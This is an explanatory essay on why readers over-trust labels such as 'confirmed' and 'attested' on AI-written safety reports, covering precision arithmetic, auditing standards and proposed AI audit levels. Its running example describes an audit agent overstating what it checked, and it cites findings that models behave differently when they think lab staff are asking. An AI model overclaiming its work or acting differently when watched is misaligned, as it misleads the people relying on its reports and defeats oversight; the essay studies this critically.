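# Assurance labels on machine-generated safety reports and why readers over-trust them

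## What a safety report claims and when a label on it is evidence

A machine-generated safety report is a document, written wholly or mostly by software, that states how safe, secure or compliant something is. The software is usually a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Often it is an AI agent, a language model that can also open files, run commands and call other programs. These systems now write security audits of code, compliance reports, and reviews of other AI systems.

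Machine-generated safety reports borrow the words "attested", "certified", "verified" and "confirmed" from auditing, product testing and security research. The words have exact meanings in those fields, and a reader who knows those meanings expects a certain amount of work behind each word. An assurance label is a word or mark of this kind, which indicates how far to rely on a claim. The claim's evidential basis is the set of checks that a person or machine actually did, and their results. A language model can write "confirmed" as easily as "possible", so the label can fail to match the evidential basis without any visible sign in the prose.

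### The parts of a report

Suppose an AI agent audits a company's billing service, the program that issues invoices and takes payments, and ends its report with "audit complete, two confirmed vulnerabilities, otherwise secure". A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit. According to its log, the agent opened 140 of the service's 400 source files, ran a scanning tool over those files, and sent some requests it had written itself to a test copy of the service. It found one vulnerability when a request with another customer's invoice number returned that customer's invoice. It inferred the other from reading the code and never triggered it.

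The agent examined 140 files in one version of the service. It ran a scan, did some reading and sent a few requests, then concluded that two faults exist and the rest is sound. The evidence for one fault is an invoice that should have stayed private, while the evidence for the other is a passage of code and the agent's interpretation of it. The report gives both faults the same label, "confirmed". It also uses "complete" as a label, which a reader may take to mean that the agent covered the whole service, but the log is evidence only that the run ended.

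An engineer with the log open can see that only one of the two reported faults has a reproducer, a script or input that makes the fault happen again. A compliance officer who copies the agent's sentence into a customer's security questionnaire may see none of this, and the customer certainly does not. The words "otherwise secure" matter most to both of them but have the least support, because the agent left 260 files unopened. Financial auditors mark such differences with separate levels of assurance, whereas the agent's sentence states all three claims in the same tone.

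### Trust, reliance and over-trust

Saying that the compliance officer "trusts" the report can describe either an attitude or a behaviour. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. The officer's confidence in the agent is trust in this sense. Reliance is behaviour, such as pasting the line into the questionnaire without opening the log.

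Trust and reliance can occur separately. An engineer with an hour left before the deadline may doubt the report and forward it anyway, while a colleague who believes every word reruns the tests because company rules require it. The difference matters when reading the research, because many experiments only ask people how much they trust a system. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured behaviour, and warn that trust scores do not show whether people relied on the right advice.

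*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which users never observe a system's actual trustworthiness. They judge it from cues, and the resulting perceived trustworthiness may be higher or lower than the actual level. A label such as a certificate is one of these cues, so it affects perceived trustworthiness. It takes almost no effort to process, which makes it attractive to busy readers but also dangerous.

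Over-trust means relying on a claim more than the evidence for it warrants. Lee and See use the word for the attitude alone, but behaviour is easier to count and causes the harm. A simple measure is the rate at which readers rely on labelled claims minus the rate at which those claims are true. If readers treat 80 of every 100 "confirmed" findings as settled, and 33 of the 100 are real, the gap is 47 percentage points. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Another is that readers don't know how often labelled claims are true, which takes some work to calculate.

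### The precision of a label

Suppose the agent raises 100 candidate findings over a year of audits, and 10 of them are real faults. It labels 90% of the real faults and 20% of the other findings "confirmed". The label then covers 9 real faults and 18 false findings, so its precision, the share of labelled findings that are real, is 9 out of 27, or one third.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in general form:

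P(real | label) = P(label | real) × P(real) ÷ [P(label | real) × P(real) + P(label | not real) × P(not real)]

With the numbers above, that is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.18) = 1/3. The intuitive answer is closer to 90%, because it is easy to confuse the share of real faults that get the label with the share of labelled findings that are real. A vendor can truthfully advertise the first figure, but someone reading a report needs the second.

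Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, rearranged the formula into a test for any label. A label should raise a reader's belief in a claim only if true claims get it at a higher rate than false ones, that is, if P(label | real) is greater than P(label | not real). The ratio of these probabilities measures the strength of the evidence. Here it is 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5, so the label multiplies the odds that a finding is real by 4.5, from 1 to 9 to 1 to 2. To reach 90% precision from the same initial odds, the agent would have to cut its false labels from 18 to one.

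The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of candidates that are real. In the table, only this share changes, and the agent stays the same.

| Real faults per 1,000 candidates | Real findings labelled "confirmed" | False findings labelled "confirmed" | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 198 | 4% |
| 50 | 45 | 190 | 19% |
| 100 | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| 300 | 270 | 140 | 66% |
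| 500 | 450 | 100 | 82% |

An agent that looks dependable on a neglected codebase full of flaws will therefore look much worse on a well-kept one. Published test results can mislead for the same reason. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that label references in scientific papers by flagging those that seem made up. More than half the references in its main test set were fabricated, and about 92% of the flags from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were correct on that set. Kim and colleagues estimate that only around 2% of references in submitted papers are fabricated, and at that rate about 16% of the same model's flags would be correct. For the most aggressive tools, fewer than one flag in 35 would be correct, even though they catch at least 87% of the fabrications. Some small models flagged more than 95% of all references, so they had a very high detection rate but their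 flags carried almost no information.

This arithmetic does not cover the phrase "otherwise secure", because the 100 candidates include only what the agent raised, not faults in files it never opened. Edelman's test still applies to a clean report, one that states that no problem was found. Such a report is evidence of security only if secure services get it more often than insecure ones. An agent that ends every audit with "otherwise secure" fails this test, however good its scanning tool is.

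How far a reader should rely on a label that is right one time in three depends on the consequences of the decision. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the machine when its recommendation differs from the person's own, and over-reliance as anything above the level that a rational decision-maker with the same information would choose. This definition helps show why the simple gap between reliance and truth is a poor guide to what the reader should do. If a patch takes ten minutes and an open hole could expose every invoice, the engineer should patch all 27 "confirmed" findings, even though 18 of the patches will be unnecessary. If the decision is whether to announce a breach to customers, a one-in-three chance calls for more checking first.

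Guo and colleagues also distinguish relying too much from relying on the wrong items. If an engineer accepts 9 of the 27 findings at random, the rate of reliance matches the label's precision, so the gap between them is zero, but only about 3 of those 9 findings will be real. A reader can therefore have a gap of zero despite poor judgement, or a positive gap despite good judgement. The gap is still a useful first measure because it needs only two counts. It works best when "relying" means taking the claim as true without a check, not merely acting on it as a precaution.

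### Why a label can carry information at all

For a label to pass Edelman's test, something must prevent it from being attached to false claims. An economic theory of what that might be goes back to Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*. Employers cannot see ability when they hire, so they rely on what Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, called imperfect indicators, especially education. An indicator can work if able people can acquire it with less expense or effort than others.

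Suppose a "verified" mark on software brings a vendor $10,000 in extra sales. A careful vendor can pass the tests for $4,000, while a careless one would have to spend $15,000 on repairs first. Only the careful vendor applies, so a buyer can infer from the mark that the vendor is careful. If the cost falls to $1,000 for both, both apply, every product carries the mark, and a buyer learns nothing from it. Raising the cost to $8,000 for both would not help, because the mark is informative only when passing costs careless vendors more than careful ones.

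The issuer of a label is often a third party, whose incentives matter as much as the applicant's. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Audits sold for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that auditors skipped some of them. An independent agency took its own measurements at the same places and found that 29% of the audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit.

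For half of the 473 plants, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, had the independent agency repeat a random fifth of their readings, and in the second year tied their pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants then cut their emissions. Because the changes were tested as a package, the experiment cannot separate the effect of independence from the effect of punishment. It does show that the same kind of label, from auditors with the same qualifications, can vary greatly in reliability.

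The label Edelman studied had neither safeguard. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to the websites it certified and, by one account, had revoked two certifications in ten years. Edelman compared the seals with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose programs visited sites, signed up with throwaway email addresses and counted the spam that followed. Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. SiteAdvisor's tests measured somewhat different things from TRUSTe's privacy rules, and Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. In an earlier reply to the research, TRUSTe (2006) objected that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes first. But a 12% failure rate does not rebut the finding, because it doesn't show whether the applicants who failed were the untrustworthy ones.

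According to Edelman, the market for a worthless seal survives because some users are slow to see through it. Respectable companies took the seal early on and gave it a good reputation, which later applicants benefited from.

### What cheap text does to the label

One argument that labels on machine-written reports deserve little weight starts from Edelman's inequality, which is plain algebra, and adds the premise that the inequality usually holds because of cost, independence and punishment. The Gujarat experiment supports that premise well, at least where a third party issues the label.

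The next premise is that language models remove the effort of writing convincing text, whether its claims are true or false. The best evidence comes from job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, an online market for short-term work. Before language models were common, tailoring a proposal to the job helped an applicant about as much as lowering the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted who would finish the job. Once the models were common, employers would pay much less extra for tailoring, and it no longer predicted completion. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked at the same platform around the launch of its own AI writing tool and found that the correlation between tailored letters and employer replies fell by 52%. The correlation also fell for letters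 written without the tool. If the same happens with audits, a "confirmed" label will lose value even when it comes from a careful human tester.

The comparison with cover letters may not extend to all security findings. A cover letter is only text, but a security finding can include a reproducer, a script that the reader can run. The premise holds for the word "confirmed" but not for a reproducer, which is still far easier to supply for a real fault than for an imaginary one.

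Independence is also weaker, according to this argument. The agent that audits the billing service may be the same model that wrote the code, and the company that wants a good result picks the model and writes its instructions. The company can also rerun the audit. Suppose an insecure service gets a clean report 30% of the time and a secure one 90% of the time. A clean report is then fair evidence, because a secure service is three times as likely to get one. If the company runs five independent audits and shows only the best, the insecure service gets a clean report 83% of the time and the secure one almost always, so the secure service is only 1.2 times as likely to get one. A company can do this with an agent in an afternoon, while plants in Gujarat had to find and pay a new auditor.

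The premise about punishment is the most contestable. A program has no licence or fee to lose, so any penalty has to fall on the company that runs or sells it. A vendor whose agent audits for thousands of customers may have more to lose from one proven false label than a small audit firm does. But a label can be proven false only if somebody checks the report, and the volume of reports makes it less likely that anyone checks a given one by hand.

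The main reply is that machines also make checking less work. In an early example, Edelman used automated visits to assess hundreds of thousands of sites, while a previous researcher had scored 200 by hand. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), researchers worked out by hand why code-auditing tools raise false alarms, then had Codex, an AI coding agent, sort 5,896 of them by cause. An overseer who could repeat only one pollution reading in five might, with software, be able to repeat every test.

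A check that takes little effort still has to be accurate. When Kim and colleagues had a language model look up references in several databases, it caught 97% of the fabricated ones but also flagged 48% of the genuine ones, because it tended to treat a single missing record as proof of fraud. They also tested a two-stage method, in which a rule-based program settled the clear cases and passed only the uncertain ones to a language model. This method caught 99% of the fabrications and flagged about 4% of the genuine references. If 2% of references are fabricated, about one flag in 25 is correct with the first method and about one in three with the second. Kim and colleagues treat the two-stage result as an upper bound, because they developed the rule-based program alongside the benchmark.

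The reply is strongest for claims that come with something to rerun. The engineer could settle the claim about the leaked invoice in a minute, and asking for a reproducer would expose the problem with the other "confirmed" vulnerability. The reply is much weaker for "otherwise secure", because the only real way to check that claim is to audit the 260 files the agent never opened.

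## What an auditor's assurance promises

Financial auditors have long dealt with the problem of the 260 unopened files. They give a conclusion about a company's accounts as a whole without examining every invoice it issues, and banks and investors rely on that conclusion. Professional standards make this possible by setting how much work auditors must do before they give a conclusion and how they may word it. For subjects other than past financial results, such as security controls or water use, the main international standard is ISAE 3000 (Revised), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2015) is a national edition of it.

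### What counts as an assurance engagement

The standard defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner, the person or firm that does the checking, gathers evidence to give a conclusion that raises other people's confidence in some information. The responsible party answers for the thing being examined, and the intended users are the people the practitioner expects to use the report. In the billing service example, the AI agent takes the practitioner's place, the company that runs the service is the responsible party, and the customer who sent the security questionnaire is the intended user.

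The information must come from measuring something against benchmarks, called criteria. "Secure" is a poor criterion, because two competent people could examine the same service and disagree about whether it is secure. "No logged-in customer can open another customer's invoice" is a better one, because a single test can show it to be false. Suppose the company repairs the leak the agent found and then states that its service meets this criterion. The practitioner has to find out whether the statement contains a material misstatement, meaning an error or omission serious enough to affect a user's decision.

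To give that assurance, the practitioner needs evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. The agent's evidence fell short on both, and more of it would not have made up for the poor quality. Even if the agent had read all 400 files, it would not have triggered the second fault.

Engagement risk is the risk that the practitioner gives the wrong conclusion when the information is materially misstated. Auditors usually split it into two factors:

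engagement risk = P(misstated) × P(missed | misstated)

The first factor describes the company before anyone checks, and the second describes the practitioner's work. Suppose one in five statements of this kind is wrong, and the practitioner wants an engagement risk of 5%. The procedures may then miss at most a quarter of the wrong statements. If the company has a poor record and half of such statements are wrong, the procedures may miss only one in ten. A practitioner who follows this model does more work on the worse company, so the same wording in the report carries a similar risk of error for both companies. An agent that runs the same scan on every codebase doesn't adjust in this way, so its "secure" label is least reliable where faults are most common.

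### Reasonable assurance, limited assurance and no assurance

Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner can give reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance requires enough work to reduce the engagement risk to an acceptably low level, and the practitioner then states an opinion in positive form. Limited assurance requires less work and leaves a higher risk, and the practitioner reports only whether anything came up that suggests a material misstatement. An agreed-upon procedures engagement gives no assurance. The client and the practitioner agree on a list of steps, the practitioner carries them out and reports the results, and readers draw their own conclusions.

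| Type of engagement | Work behind the report | Possible wording for the billing service |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Enough to make the engagement risk acceptably low | "In our opinion, the company's statement is correct in all material respects." |
| Limited assurance | Less work and a higher risk, but enough to be meaningful | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the statement is materially misstated." |
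| Agreed-upon procedures | Only the steps on the agreed list | "We sent 40 requests with other customers' invoice numbers. None returned an invoice." |

ISAE 3000 sets no percentage for either level of assurance, but invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Suppose the company's statement has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a correct statement always gets a clean conclusion. If the engagement risk is 5%, a clean conclusion lowers the reader's probability that the statement is wrong to about 6%. If the engagement risk is 15%, that probability falls only to about 16%. The standard requires limited assurance to raise users' confidence by "clearly more than inconsequential" amounts, and a practitioner would struggle to defend a drop of four percentage points as meeting that requirement.

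This requirement matters because someone who checked nothing can truthfully write that nothing came to their attention. The sentence has some value in an accountant's report because the standard obliges the accountant to plan procedures that could have found a problem. A language model can produce the same sentence whether it opened 140 files or none.

When the evidence supports neither level of assurance, and a qualified conclusion would not be enough for the users, the practitioner must decline to give a conclusion or withdraw from the job. The agent did neither for the 260 unopened files, for which it should have entered "no conclusion".

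ISAE 3000 exempts some opinions that readers may find reassuring, but only if they meet four conditions. The opinion must be incidental to a larger job, and the report must be restricted to the users it names. Those users must have agreed in writing that the job is not an assurance engagement, and the report must not present it as one. A company might claim this exemption by saying that its agent's report was meant only as advice. But if a compliance officer pastes "otherwise secure" from the report into a customer's questionnaire, that breaks the restriction on users.

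### Whether an AI agent can give assurance

Competent practitioners who aren't accountants may claim to follow the assurance standard ISAE 3000 if they accept rules on ethics and quality control at least as demanding as those for accountants. An AI agent could do much of a practitioner's work, but it meets some of the requirements far more easily than others.

An AI agent can apply criteria more evenly than a human team, because it can ask the same question about all 400 files. But a company that writes the agent's instructions could pick a benchmark that the service is sure to pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and recommends that auditors be able to define their own tests instead of validating ones that the company selected. In a machine-run audit, this would require someone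 outside the company to write the agent's instructions, or at least approve them.

A machine can contribute most by gathering evidence. Human auditors take samples because their time is expensive, while an agent could open every file and send thousands of test requests, which would supply much of the evidence missing for a claim such as "otherwise secure". The quality of the evidence then depends on who records it. A log from a separate program that the agent cannot edit is much better evidence that the agent opened a file than the agent's own statement. In October 2026, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), a professional body for accountants, issued a practice aid on AI. According to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026), the aid warns that AI can distort evidence and audit judgements unless firms strengthen their controls, supervision and professional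 scepticism.

ISAE 3000 defines professional scepticism as an attitude that includes a questioning mind. Whether a program behaves sceptically matters more here than whether it can have an attitude. A firm can test this by putting a forged record among genuine ones and checking whether the program challenges it.

Competence has two parts in the standard, expertise in the subject and skill in the work of assurance itself, such as planning and weighing evidence. A firm can measure much of the first by planting 100 known faults in a copy of the code and counting how many the agent misses. The result estimates the second factor in the formula for engagement risk. Such an estimate is much harder to get for a human team, because nobody can afford to have the team repeat the audit hundreds of times. It holds only for the version of the agent that the firm tested, and only for faults that resemble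 the planted ones. The expertise must also cover the whole subject. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

An auditor's independence depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, and what else the auditor sells to the client, so better software cannot supply it. Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to keep auditing strictly separate from consulting and to avoid depending heavily on any one client. Other fields typically set that limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, gives the example of an evaluator that helped design the controls it reviews (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). A vendor whose agents both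 write and audit the code is in much the same position. An outside firm that runs the agent under its own instructions can avoid this problem, at least if the firm has no stake in the result.

AI can also weaken a human auditor's independence. In November 2026 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, published guidance on this risk. As Wraight (2026) reports in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, the FRC considers that sharing AI-derived insights with the audited company can threaten an auditor's integrity, objectivity and independence. It does not ban the use of AI. If an auditor's tool advises the company on how to run a control, the auditor may later have to judge that control.

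An AI agent cannot be the responsible person that ISAE 3000 requires. Every engagement under the standard has a partner who is responsible for the work and the report and who, where required, holds authority from a professional, legal or regulatory body. The partner belongs to a firm with its own system of quality control. Without a firm and a partner responsible for it, an agent's report cannot give assurance under this standard, however thorough the agent was. An auditor or a careful reader can still use the report's list of procedures and results as evidence.

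Regulators have kept to this division of labour. According to a summary by AI Directory, FRC guidance of June 2025 left audit firms free to choose their tools but told them to keep people responsible for the work and to document how they use AI. In March 2026 the FRC added its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), on tools that write text or act with some independence, which it describes as the first guidance of its kind from any audit regulator. GRC Report's *FRC Sets Guardrails for AI in Audit While Keeping Responsibility Firmly Human* lists the main risks that the FRC sees: auditors may misuse an output, the output may be deficient, or the work may depart from auditing standards. Firms and the individuals who sign for audits stay fully accountable, and *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI* (Hinks, 2026) likewise reports that accountability remains with "people".

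The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) groups the safeguards under system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review. It leaves auditors to decide how much of each they need, using professional judgement. In November 2026 the IAASB published the first of four guides on how firms can apply its quality management standards to AI tools, as Umesh (2026) reports in *IAASB issues initial guidance on AI tools in audit quality management*. The FRC, the IAASB and the AICPA all treat AI as a tool that audit firms use.

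A responsible signer gives customers more reason to trust an agent's reported miss rate, because someone can be penalized if the figure is false. Customers need this because the vendor has good reason to publish its most flattering test. If they already knew that the agent missed half as many faults as a human team, they would learn more from its unsigned report than from the team's signed one, and a rule that counted only the signed report as assurance would look like protection for a profession. A signature helps little if the partner signs without opening the log. It then adds liability but no evidence, so its worth depends on how likely someone is to discover an error.

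### How readers understand the two levels

Readers can overestimate an auditor's assurance even when the auditor has done the work. Accounting researchers use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what readers expect from assurance and what auditors believe it provides. Limited assurance seems especially likely to produce this gap, because only a trained reader would notice how its wording differs from that of a full opinion.

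In *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, Low and Boo (2012) tested whether readers do notice. Each participant judged a report that gave either limited or reasonable assurance. Some reports contained contrasting statements, which compare the amount of evidence and the level of assurance with those of the other type of report. They also measured how much each participant knew about assurance.

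Participants could not tell the two levels of assurance apart when the reports lacked the contrasting statements. The rules at the time required the statements only in limited assurance reports, and when only those reports included them, only the better-informed participants could distinguish the levels. Both groups could do so when both types of report included the statements. Untrained readers therefore do not take "nothing has come to our attention" to mean a lower level of assurance unless the report also explains that a higher level exists.

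*Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) compared how large the difference between the levels of assurance seems to readers and to auditors. The 110 auditors came from large accounting firms and had an average of 8.7 years of experience. The readers were 117 MBA students who represented private investors, and 59% of them had invested before. Everyone read about a fictional electronics manufacturer under pressure to use less fresh water, its statement that it had beaten its target, and an auditor's report on that statement. Half the conditions used a limited assurance report, which described a review as "substantially less in scope" than an examination. The others used a reasonable assurance report with an opinion.

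Participants rated how confident they were that the statement was fairly stated, accurate and complete, each on an 11-point scale. Bhaskar and colleagues averaged the three ratings:

| Assurance level | Auditors | MBA students | Students minus auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 5.80 (61 people) | 6.49 (58 people) | +0.69 (p = 0.040) |
| Reasonable | 7.52 (49 people) | 7.38 (59 people) | −0.14 (p = 0.665) |

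The students were only 0.89 points less confident under limited assurance than under reasonable assurance, about half the auditors' drop of 1.72. The two groups agreed closely under reasonable assurance. The experiment also varied whether the company wrote its report mainly for investors or for a wider public, but this made no significant difference to either group's confidence.

The result is suggestive but not strong. A gap of 0.69 points is roughly a third of a standard deviation. The test of whether the gap changes with the level of assurance gave p = 0.042, but it was one-tailed, counting only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08. The auditors' answers are also a benchmark that isn't necessarily correct, as Bhaskar and colleagues point out, since nobody compared either group's confidence with how often such statements turn out to be wrong. If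 auditors underrate limited assurance, the students may have been more accurate.

A real gap is also more plausible because participants had to answer questions about the assurance level correctly before continuing, so inattention cannot explain the result. Readers who skim may make larger errors. Under limited assurance, the students were about 0.9 points more confident than the auditors that the statement was fair and accurate, but only about 0.2 points more confident that it was complete. The students may have understood that a lighter check can miss an omission but not that it can also miss an error, though the experiment was not designed to test that difference.

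The students also tended to find the company's management more credible when it had chosen reasonable assurance (p = 0.060), while the auditors did not. Spence's theory predicts this kind of inference when a signal is costly. Auditors may infer little about management from a choice of limited assurance, because that is the usual choice in this market. Fewer than 10% of the large US companies that publish sustainability reports pay for reasonable assurance.

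The results of the two experiments are consistent. In the second, the limited assurance report included the kind of contrast Low and Boo recommend, and readers ranked the levels of assurance correctly but underestimated the difference between them. Neither study used machine-written reports, and both measured how people judged a report, not whether they acted on it, so the findings apply to AI agents only by analogy. The analogy is not reassuring, because the agent's report on the billing service contained no contrast at all, and a reader had no reason to suspect that "confirmed" could cover different amounts of work.

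### Four assurance levels for AI companies

A reader can tell from the accountants' levels whether the auditor did more or less work, but not which problems the lighter work could have missed. Brundage and colleagues try to specify those problems for audits of frontier AI companies, whose models are at most about a year behind the best. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and list what the auditor can see at each level, how long the audit lasts and what it could still miss.

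The levels differ most in how much access the auditor has. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Gray-box access also lets the auditor see some of the model's internals, and white-box access lets the auditor see all of them, including the numerical weights the model learns in training.

| Level | Duration | Access | Sample conclusion | What it cannot detect |
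|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, some internal documents, the company's written statements | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
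| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access, samples of training logs, records of past incidents, interviews with staff | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The auditor can see all major training runs, and computing records show no hidden run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware suppliers |
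| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, unannounced visits, several independent teams | Hardware and cryptographic records confirm compliance, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively lying. Audits at these two levels can therefore catch carelessness but are unlikely to catch fraud. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment, and someone other than the audited company has to pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for international agreements, where each side assumes that the other will cheat if it can.

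They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

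An AAL measures confidence in the audit's conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor. A buyer who sees "AAL-3" in a brochure could easily miss this, much as the MBA students underestimated the difference between the accountants' levels. The name of the lowest level probably confuses readers too. AAL-1 shares the term "limited assurance" with ISAE 3000, although Brundage and colleagues concede that standards in some other fields would not count such work as an audit.

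The list of things each level cannot detect is the most useful part of the scheme, because it gives readers something specific to doubt. Recent research adds to the list for AAL-1. In August 2026 the research lab Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they believe is asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Some older models showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. An auditor with only black-box access may therefore be measuring how a model behaves towards auditors rather than towards ordinary users.

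*Frontier AI Auditing* gives machines a large part in this work. Its proposals include automating audit procedures wherever feasible, which could lower the cost, and having AI summarise material too sensitive for the auditors to see directly. Monitoring by software would also help because AI companies change their systems so often that a conclusion can become misleading within days, a problem that a one-off report cannot solve. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when they change. At AAL-2, with several organisations involved, a lead auditor still takes responsibility for the result.

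The AALs are still a proposal. Brundage and colleagues say that some recent assessments reached the AAL-1 standard, but no published audit or safety report appears to have stated its own AAL by early December 2026. In October, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) described the access required at AAL-2 and above as the most expansive audit scope in the literature. AVERI, which proposed the AALs, plans pilot audits but does not intend to become a regular auditor, as its founder Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI*.

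A competing scheme from the same month as the AALs, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), does grade the system itself. Its lowest rating means the assessors had too little access to judge, and the next means they had access and found the system below basic industry expectations. The overall rating can't exceed the rating of the worst stage in the system's development and use. An unexamined part therefore lowers the overall rating, whereas the billing agent's "otherwise secure" applied the findings from the examined part to everything else.

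Demand for audits is growing faster than agreement on what they should contain. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with the White House that calls for outside auditors or evaluators. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire them by 31 December, but the pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the work. Desai points out that the accord does not define who may do the assessments or what independence requires, though this criticism also suits the interests of a firm that sells accredited assurance. Under the accord, a company could keep its promise with three weeks of black-box testing or several years of full access, and in both cases announce that it has an external auditor.

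## What attestation and certification mean

"Attested" is even vaguer than "audited", because accountants, product testers and computer engineers use it to mean three different things. If an AI agent ends its report on the billing service with "security attested", a customer may assume that an independent accountant examined the service, when in fact a server only signed a file.

### Three meanings of attestation

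In an attestation engagement, an independent accountant reports on something that another party is responsible for. US standards recognise three kinds. An examination gives reasonable assurance, a review gives limited assurance, and agreed-upon procedures give none, so a statement can go through an attestation engagement without gaining any assurance. Even an examination covers only the matters identified in the report. For example, Thomson Reuters published an examination report in which the accountant concludes that some of the company's content meets the criteria in an attachment. The accountant studied the company's internal controls to plan the work but gives no opinion on whether they are effective.

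ISO/IEC 17000:2020 is the vocabulary standard for conformity assessment, the field that tests, inspects and certifies products, services and organisations. It defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that "fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". Before the decision, someone has to choose what to examine, then test or inspect it, and then review whether the results are good enough to decide on. The issuer doesn't have to be independent. When a manufacturer attests to its own product, the attestation is called a declaration, and when an outside body does so, it is called certification. A company could therefore call its own billing service "attested" on its own word, as long as it had done the tests and made the decision.

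In computing, an attestation is a message that a machine signs. RFC 9334 (2023), from the standards body Internet Engineering Task Force, describes remote attestation, which lets one computer check what another is running. Suppose a customer wants to know whether the auditing agent is the version its vendor advertises. As the agent's server starts up, a protected chip takes a digital fingerprint of each program the server loads. A verifier, a program the customer trusts, sends the server a random number. The chip signs the fingerprints together with that number, which shows that the answer is not a recording of an earlier one. The verifier compares the fingerprints with those the vendor has published and sends its result to the customer, who decides whether to trust the server.

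Software provenance records apply the same idea to files. A build server signs a statement that gives a program's fingerprint, the source code it came from and the system that built it. A customer can use the record to detect an altered copy, but not to check the original source code for flaws.

| | Accounting | Conformity assessment | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attests | An independent accountant | The maker, a customer or an outside body | A machine or program with a signing key |
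| What they state | A conclusion about information or controls, or the results of agreed steps | An object meets specified requirements | Facts about a machine or a file |
| Example for the billing service | "In our opinion, the company's statement is correct in all material respects." | "Version 4.2 meets the access requirements." | "This server is running the program with this fingerprint." |
| What the reader still has to ask | Which level of assurance, and against which criteria? | Who issued it, and after which tests? | Is the program any good? |

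The accounting and computing senses of "attestation" differ most on independence. Accountants may not attest to their own work, but in remote attestation a machine attests to its own state. The method relies on a chip that the machine's owner can't easily tamper with.

Remote attestation can still improve a machine-generated report by giving a customer strong evidence that the version of the agent that audited the billing service is the one whose miss rate the vendor published.

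### What a valid signature proves

Suppose the agent's report on the billing service contains the false sentence "No customer can open another customer's invoice". The vendor signs the report, and a customer checks the signature. A small version of RSA, a common signature method, shows what this check involves.

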